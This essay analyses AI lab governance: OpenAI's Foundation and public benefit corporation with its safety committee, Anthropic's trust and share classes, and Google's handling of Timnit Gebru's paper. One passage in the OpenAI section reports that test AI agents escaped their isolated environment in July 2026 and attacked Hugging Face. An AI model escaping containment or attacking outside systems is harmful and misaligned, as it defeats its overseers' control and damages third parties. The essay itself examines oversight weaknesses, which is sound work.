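The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. Previously, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. That cap no longer exists, and all shareholders now hold ordinary equity. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft kept 27%, worth about $135 billion. Employees and other investors held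 the remaining 47% or so. Altman reportedly took no shares.

The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The October stakes implied a value of about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might benefit from caution.

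The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give it alone the right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors. Other shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This loophole is quite narrow at the October 2025 stakes. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Without Microsoft, the remaining shareholders would have only 47% and could not reach two-thirds. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The threat could become more serious if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

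### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions on which that office agreed not to object. Delaware obtained nearly identical conditions. Neither party can end the California agreement without the other's consent, and they must take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

The most important condition is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' returns as directors usually do. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost $5 billion in revenue and slightly reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack. Ordinary directors could weigh the lost revenue against the lower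 risk, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the shareholders' loss. A director could still argue that the mission itself needs the money, because OpenAI has always said it must raise capital to pursue the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, enforces this priority. The company must give it by contract "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require changes to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

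The attorneys general also slightly limited the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. California required that, within a year, at least one more "current" Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware requires at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their different duties.

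Another condition requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research and AI models. The memorandum's wording is broad enough that the Foundation could ask for compute to test a model, although it doesn't mention chips by name. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. This makes the condition much stronger than the promise to the Superalignment team, which had to accept a refusal from the executives.

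The attorneys general also receive information. Senior members of the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, or to weaker rights for its Class N shares. None of these terms requires notice of a model release. A company can release a model far faster than a court can hear a case, so the attorneys general are mainly useful for protecting the committee's powers and punishing neglect of those powers afterwards.

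### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee can intervene in that decision.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive is very close to having both decision management and decision control, since he runs the organisation that builds the model and also approves its release. The committee is meant to separate these roles. How well it does so depends on whether every major release needs its approval or goes ahead unless it objects. If its approval is required, the committee can wait until it has enough evidence, but if it can only object, it has to find a problem before the release. OpenAI has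 not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that define the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell which rule applies.

Kolter gave the best available evidence in his testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its "final review". This suggests that it reviews models before release. He also said that nobody had pushed back. The committee's power is therefore more than a formality, but it is hard to judge from two delays, without dates or reasons, how it would handle a release that mattered a great deal to the company.

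The most serious known incident happened before any release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents later joined the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

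The committee's remit includes safety during development, so it covered these decisions. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about them in time. If nobody did, its formal right to stop the test gave it no real authority. The committee is made up of part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no Foundation staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

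OpenAI's written rules were also out of date. In September 2026 the Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. It then judged that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached this level in cyber operations, without having updated the document. It paused some of Astra's training and promised an update in August. In May it had also published a narrower policy to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking that policy, but the policy mostly covers models released externally and applies much less to internal tests.

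### A lawsuit, a new director and a planned listing

Musk had asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject his claims because he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

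The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict removed a threat to the new structure without settling whether the change was proper. It also left the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce the nonprofit's obligations. The case did make public information about OpenAI's governance that the company had not volunteered, including Kolter's account of the committee.

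In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

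Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation a second director who does not serve the company, which meets Delaware's condition. It probably meets California's too, unless "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025. He also brings technical expertise that the committee badly needs. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and will not take part in its work on OpenAI or in any of the center's model evaluations.

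OpenAI also wants to list its shares on a stock market. In June 2026 it said it had filed confidentially to do so, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's value at $852 billion. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given concerns about safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

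The Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors for as long as it holds its Class N shares, so a stock market listing would not necessarily end its control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the committee's contract would survive a listing. New shareholders would add to the pressure for profit. But listed companies have to disclose much more about their boards and risks, so the public might learn more about OpenAI from a listing than it has from the 2025 conditions.

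### How much control the Foundation has

In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, calls the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". There is a reasonable case for this view. In 2023 OpenAI's board answered to almost nobody outside the organization. Now two attorneys general have specific commitments to enforce and, in California at least, scheduled meetings with the people who made them. Not For Private Gain thinks this could produce more oversight in practice than the old structure, even though the nonprofit has less power over the business. The Foundation can also replace the company's directors, and its committee has already delayed models.

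The main weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. The Foundation could dismiss the company's board for neglecting the mission, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. Kolter and Christiano can object, but the shared directors can outvote them. The power to dismiss would be a much stronger check if most of the Foundation's directors had no role in the company.

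Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing without having to ask, but their loyalties conflict. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

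The mission is also difficult to enforce because it is broad. The nonprofit's early filings promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase it has since dropped. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety, since neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. The attorneys general partly addressed this by giving the mission priority in safety decisions. But a court would still have to judge whether a particular release benefits humanity, and directors could defend almost any answer in good faith.

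In 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. By September 2026 it rated OpenAI compliant or presumed compliant on most conditions, and potentially in breach of three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. This mixed verdict seems right, but it rests on very little public evidence, because OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report and "presumed compliant" often meant only that nobody had seen a breach.

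Neither the restructuring nor the conditions would prevent a repeat of November 2023. If the Foundation replaced the company's board over a safety dispute, the staff could again threaten to leave. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032, so it could again offer the staff a place to continue much of their work. The attorneys general can't make researchers stay, though they can defend the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

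### A governance map and a decision register

Many of these uncertainties come from missing information, and OpenAI could supply much of it without changing its structure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every leading laboratory begin by publishing how it makes decisions. A governance map would name who holds each power to stop training or a release, who can override that person, and which body must hear about the override. A decision register would record, before the laboratory acts:

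- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who made it
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it

The laboratory would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary, while an independent supervisor would read the full record and keep objectors' names confidential. Laboratories would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long independent experts took to check it.

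Publication is meant as a first step that a laboratory can take alone, because it reveals little to competitors and does not require anyone to slow down. Contracts would then place a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to stop certain actions. A common fund would pay the supervisors, so that no laboratory pays its own. Legislation would eventually make this arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and find that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This supports starting small, but the list includes only mechanisms that caught on, so it cannot show how many similar rules failed.

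OpenAI already has part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Kolter is a named person with the power to stop a release, and he has disclosed two formal delays. The public still doesn't know when or why they happened, or who could have overridden him. A register would have been even more useful in the earlier cases, where it could have shown who refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips and who decided on 27 June 2026 that a test did not need to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to cover such early decisions because a release is often the last of hundreds of decisions.

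A laboratory could still write the record after the fact, or define "decision" narrowly enough to exclude awkward ones. But an honest record could have more effect at OpenAI than at most laboratories, because the attorneys general can go to court. A dated record of a warning and who overrode it would give them specific evidence to bring.

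## Anthropic: a trust, the founders and an employee vote

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. They needed investors' money but did not want investors to decide how the company handled a dangerous technology. OpenAI had dealt with this by putting a nonprofit in control of the business. Anthropic's founders instead gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to choose a growing share of its directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it also gave the founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and employees a say over one of the trust's directors.

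### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest, but they are not accountable to the public. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that directors still have strong incentives to put shareholders first, because shareholders elect them and companies often pay them in shares.

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs or benefits a transaction has for people who never agreed to it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or go elsewhere. But if a model helped someone attack a power grid, the people who lost electricity would have no contract with Anthropic and no way to make it pay for the damage. The company expected such effects to be unusually large in AI and the law to lag behind them, so it wanted most directors to be chosen by someone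 other than investors.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and it shares the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's legal design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but members of the public cannot. The trust therefore improves directors' incentives more than their accountability to the people it is meant to protect.

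### How the trustees are chosen and how their seats grew

The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and still chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees decide by majority vote and must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

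Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the 2023 announcement gives no figure for their pay. The amount matters because fellow trustees decide each year whether to keep each trustee, and one who depended on a large fee would have a reason to avoid conflict with the others.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages, based on time and how much money Anthropic had raised. It could elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority that Anthropic promised within four years. The company argued that young firms work better with fewer people to consult, and that a slow start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

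The board later grew to seven seats, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board that month. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. Anthropic had not announced that the trust chose Liddell, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) inferred it by elimination in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

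The trust's majority lasted less than six weeks. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, left the board on 22 May, as Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted. This left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore went five months without the majority it was entitled to, although it was up to the trustees to fill the seat.

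### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to list its shares, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
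| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with a restriction on one seat | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust and the founders vote in separate elections. The founders' 50.1% gives them control of three board seats and most other shareholder votes, but no vote on the trust's four seats. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage.

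The seven founders are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together the seven owned roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which the Class F share lets them do without losing votes.

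Anthropic has also called Ben Mann, who co-leads its experimental products team, a co-founder, but he has no part in the Class F share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the prospectus's other references to co-founders also leave him out. He can therefore presumably hold Class E shares, like other employees.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, which means at least four while all seven remain. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shareholders, who therefore decide the outcome. For example, if Class A holders support a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60–40, and the proposal passes with 60% overall.

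The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The founders can also give it up ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch. Dina adds that each founder can name successors in a confidential ranking. According to Lichtenberg, only the original seven count towards the minimum of three, so successors could not keep the share in force indefinitely.

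According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. Only about a third of the directors would then face election in any year, which would slow an investor trying to take over the board.

The trust's share has no expiry date. 凤凰网 reports that the trust lasts until ordinary shareholders end it with an 85% vote, or until it gives up its role with the board's approval. Shareholders with just over 15% of those votes could block a vote to end it. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares would not normally let them vote to end the trust.

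### What employees vote on

According to Anthropic's own summary, Class E holders can vote only on "certain limited matters". 凤凰网, which has the fullest account of these, reports that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes that director without cause (without alleging misconduct), the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the question to employees. Zinner's account of the final prospectus supports the central point, as it describes an extra approval requirement for one of the trust's seats.

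On this account, employees don't choose any director. They cannot propose a candidate or call a vote, and they have no say over the trust's other three directors. If the committee accepts the trustees' decision, employees don't vote. Their power is much weaker than under codetermination, where employees elect some directors. It is also weaker than that of Ginkgo Bioworks' employees, whose shares carry extra votes on general shareholder matters.

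Even so, the designated seat matters a great deal, because the trust needs it for a majority but has only limited power over it. The trustees can fill only three seats without anyone else's approval, and the founders' share controls three others. If the trust's three other directors wanted to delay a model and the three chosen in the general vote opposed the delay, the designated director would decide.

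Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This seems right for the designated seat, as long as the committee sides with the founders. But the committee and employees can only block a candidate or protect a sitting director. They cannot install their own candidate, so the founders would gain a board majority only if the trust had already chosen a designated director who agreed with them.

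Public accounts of the employee vote leave several details unclear. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which might include changes to employees' own rights as well as the designated seat. The accounts also don't specify whether every employee has the same number of votes, whether the ballot is secret or what majority the trustees need. If 3,000 of 5,000 eligible employees voted and 1,700 of them supported the trustees, the trustees would win under a rule requiring a majority of votes cast (57%) but lose under one requiring a majority of everyone eligible (34%).

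### Removing the designated director

Suppose the designated director has repeatedly voted with the three directors chosen in the general vote, defeating safety delays by four votes to three. The trustees believe another person would strike a better balance but have no misconduct to allege, so they decide to remove the director without cause.

The nominating committee considers the removal. If it approved, the director would leave and the trustees could nominate someone else. In this example, it refuses and sends the question to the employees.

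**If the staff vote for removal**, the director leaves despite the committee's objection. The board is then split three to three, and the trustees must nominate a successor. The committee can refuse that person too and call another staff vote. The trustees may therefore need to win two staff votes before they have a majority that supports delays.

**If the staff vote against removal**, the director stays and the board continues to reject delays by four votes to three. The trustees can still replace their other three directors, but that won't help if those three already agree with them. They could look for evidence of misconduct, though a policy disagreement would not normally count. They could also wait for the director's term to end and nominate someone else, but the committee could object again. By default, Delaware law keeps a director in office until a successor takes over. Unless Anthropic's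 charter provides otherwise, the committee might keep this director in place for years, as long as the staff kept rejecting the trustees' candidates.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee, so she may help decide whether to challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it uses the exemption to place her on the committee.

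A board can usually change who sits on its committees, but in this example the trustees could rely on only three of the seven directors, so they would not have the votes to replace her.

Employees' votes would be hard to predict. Employees know far more about Anthropic's daily work than the trustees do, and some would probably welcome a safety delay. But they may not know what directors said in private, and those with shares or options could lose money from a delay. They would also be voting against a committee that includes the company's president, so a secret ballot would be very important.

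### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If all seven directors attend, this takes four votes, so the trust's four directors could do it without support from anyone the founders elected.

If those four refused, the trustees could replace three of them at will. The last vote would have to come from the designated director, a replacement who got past the committee or the staff, or one of the three directors chosen in the general vote. Just before the listing, shareholders had elected the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. If the designated director supported Amodei, Razavi could have the deciding vote. But the founders' share now controls future elections to her seat, so she has a reason not to vote against him.

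An empty trust seat makes dismissal harder, because three votes are not a majority when six directors are present. A tied vote would leave Amodei in his job, even though he would have an obvious conflict of interest and could not break the tie under the old charter's rule.

Even if the board dismissed the chief executive, he could stay on as a director. The founders' share carries a majority of the votes for his seat, and four founders could keep him there even if every other shareholder wanted him gone. The same four could replace him as a director, but they could not remove him as chief executive without persuading enough of the other directors.

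Employees have no formal vote on the chief executive, so in a dispute over Amodei's job their real power would be the threat to leave, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023. 凤凰网 relays the view that Anthropic has made that kind of employee power part of its structure, but this is true only of a dispute over the designated director.

The employee vote could nevertheless help the trustees anticipate how staff would react in a crisis. OpenAI's directors had little idea how strongly employees would react to Altman's dismissal. If Anthropic's trustees had recently lost a staff vote over a director whom the founders supported, they would know that dismissing the chief executive might provoke a revolt.

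### Management, hiring and compute

The trust has little direct power over what Anthropic does. According to Popular AI, the October prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The chief executive and other leaders hire and manage staff, and they can dismiss a researcher without asking the trustees or holding an employee vote. The trustees advise on major decisions, particularly those involving AI risks, but executives can reject their advice.

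It is less certain whether the trustees can veto anything. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. But Anthropic's 2023 announcement and its lawyers' account mention only advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade their directors to stop the action, which may be all that "block" means here. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them before the company acted.

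The right to replace directors is a particularly weak check on decisions about compute, because contracts stay in force when the directors change. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the trustees objected to a purchase and elected new directors six months later, Anthropic would still have to pay for it. The trustees and employees also have no vote on which research team gets the chips.

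Suppliers have some influence over compute through their contracts. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing to help pay for it. At the listing, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, which carry no general vote. Broadcom's contracts, like those of other suppliers, set terms such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

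It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a contractual right to halt a release, but Anthropic's is not publicly known to have one, so its members might need the full board's support to stop a release.

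### Protection from investors

Anthropic's structure protects the company from ordinary shareholder pressure. As long as the founders agreed among themselves, an investor who bought every Class A share they did not own could not elect a single director. The company warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to shareholders.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the founders' shares were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Without such protection, a listed company that delays a profitable model could face a campaign to replace its board. Anthropic's investors can sell their shares or sue over how directors balance the company's duties, but they cannot win such a campaign without help from the founders or the trust.

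Founder control does not necessarily hurt investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can more easily demand unequal votes, so these companies may have been stronger to begin with, and the figures do not show that unequal votes improve performance.

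Supporters can also point out that no group controls everything. The founders cannot choose most of the board, and the trustees cannot freely choose the designated director. Employees can settle a dispute over that seat but cannot start one. Shareholders can end the trust if 85% agree. This makes it difficult for an investor, a single founder or a small group of trustees to take over the company.

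The checks on the trust are unusually strong and come mostly from inside Anthropic. A committee that includes the company's president can object, and an employee vote decides the result. No outside group, such as customers or people affected by AI, has a comparable role. The structure guards against investor pressure much better than against the possibility that founders and employees share an interest in growing too fast.

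Another, older argument is that investors hold the real power whatever the formal rules are. One commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* doubted that Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company whose trust or employees could stop it for months or years. Another comment was that investors accept some risk of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. For example, a 10% chance of a ruinous pause and a 90% chance of tripling their money would give them an expected 2.7 times their investment. The fact that they invested therefore does not prove that they can prevent a pause.

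The new share classes strengthen this reply, since Amazon and Google hold stock without general votes. Compute contracts are a better reason to doubt that Anthropic could pause for long. The listing and accompanying private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, more than the commitments due in the first year. Anthropic therefore seems able to afford a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would leave it owing hundreds of billions of dollars with much less revenue.

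### How independent the trustees are

Trustees who choose their own successors can become a closed group, and nobody outside Anthropic can vote them out. Shareholders could end the trust, but the 85% threshold for doing so is far too high to be a practical way of removing one poor trustee. The usual defence is that trustees chosen by shareholders would represent investors again, and trustees chosen by executives could hardly supervise them. Morley and colleagues compare the trust to a hospital board that appoints its own members. The comparison is fair, but nonprofit boards have the same weakness.

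Frazier also worries about the founders' role in choosing the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". This objection has weakened, because by October 2026 Shah was the only original trustee left. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. But the founders' early choices can still matter, because trustees tend to pick people they trust and have to consult Anthropic before appointing anyone.

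Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He therefore does not supervise his new employer. But even a trustee who owns no shares has a reason to keep Anthropic's executives happy if he or she hopes for a senior job there. A rule that trustees must wait several years before working for the company would largely solve this, but it would make good trustees somewhat harder to recruit.

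Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee has a practical defence. She knows the company well, and the committee cannot reject the trustees' choice by itself. If it objects, employees vote on the choice. However, she can help decide whether that vote takes place, and no employee or trustee can similarly call a vote on the founders' directors. An independent committee would make it much easier to defend the employee vote as a check on the trust rather than a protection for the founders.

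Independence is also of limited use without expertise. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston argued that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on the danger of losing control of AI systems. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' main job is arguably choosing directors, for which broad judgement may matter more than technical skill. They also have a broad right to request information and resources from Anthropic, though the company can withhold some, for example to protect confidential customer information. But an adviser cannot help the trustees judge the company's account of a risk if the trustees do not know what to ask. Appointing a specialist to the vacant fifth seat would be a simple improvement.

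The secrecy was harder to justify. On 7 October 2026, more than three years after the announcement, the agreement that governs the trust was still private, and loops called on Anthropic to publish it and a separate voting agreement. Outsiders could not check how shareholders might end the trust or whether the trust had promised to choose directors in a particular way. Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment and had some reason to keep its terms flexible while testing them, but it could have changed the terms without keeping them secret. Anthropic answered several of these questions in its prospectus later that month, when it needed the public to buy its shares.

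## Google: dismissals, staff protest and DeepMind's attempt at independence

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. It has no trust or nonprofit above it. Since 2018 staff have challenged management over military contracts, an ethics council and a disputed research paper. DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to make the laboratory legally independent. Management kept the final say each time, although it sometimes changed its mind.

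### The chain of command

In 2020 Google's AI researchers were split between DeepMind, a separate company in London, and Google Brain, which was part of Google Research. A scientist in Google Research worked under a research manager, who answered to a vice president. Above them were Jeff Dean, the head of the division, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Research executives controlled hiring, compute and publication, but other divisions decided who could buy the resulting technology. Google Cloud, for example, sells computing services and AI to companies and governments.

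Alphabet's board can dismiss its chief executive. In practice, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, choose the board, because their shares carry ten votes each and give them slightly more than half of all votes. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they can fill every seat. Employees have almost no say as shareholders, because the stock they receive from Alphabet is mainly non-voting.

### An order to withdraw a paper

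Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, was known for showing that facial recognition made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, submitted a conference paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks raised in the paper. Training large language models uses a great deal of energy and money. The training data is too large for anyone to check, so it includes racist and sexist language. Work on these models draws effort away from other approaches, and their convincing text can mislead people. Google already used a language model in its search engine, so the paper concerned its main business.

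On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told the team to withdraw the paper within about a week. Dean explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer published with one from Gebru in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

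Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Both accounts can be true, since those staff could have known about the project for months while the formal reviewers had a day to read the paper. Dean also acknowledged that somebody had approved the paper for submission, so he and Kacholia were reversing an approval as well as enforcing a deadline.

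Dean said Google wanted its reviews to rival those of scientific journals. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had checked his papers only for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of their literature review. The draft cited 128 works, including some of the kind Dean said it had neglected.

Journals normally send authors the reviewers' comments and let them reply. Gebru's manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response. Kacholia replied by asking her only to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Google had a fair complaint about the late submission, which was a good reason for a late review but doesn't explain why the authors couldn't answer the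 criticisms.

### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she wanted to know the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what they had said, or she would leave and work out an end date. In her version, reported by DatacenterDynamics, she refused to withdraw the paper without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after an appropriate time. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

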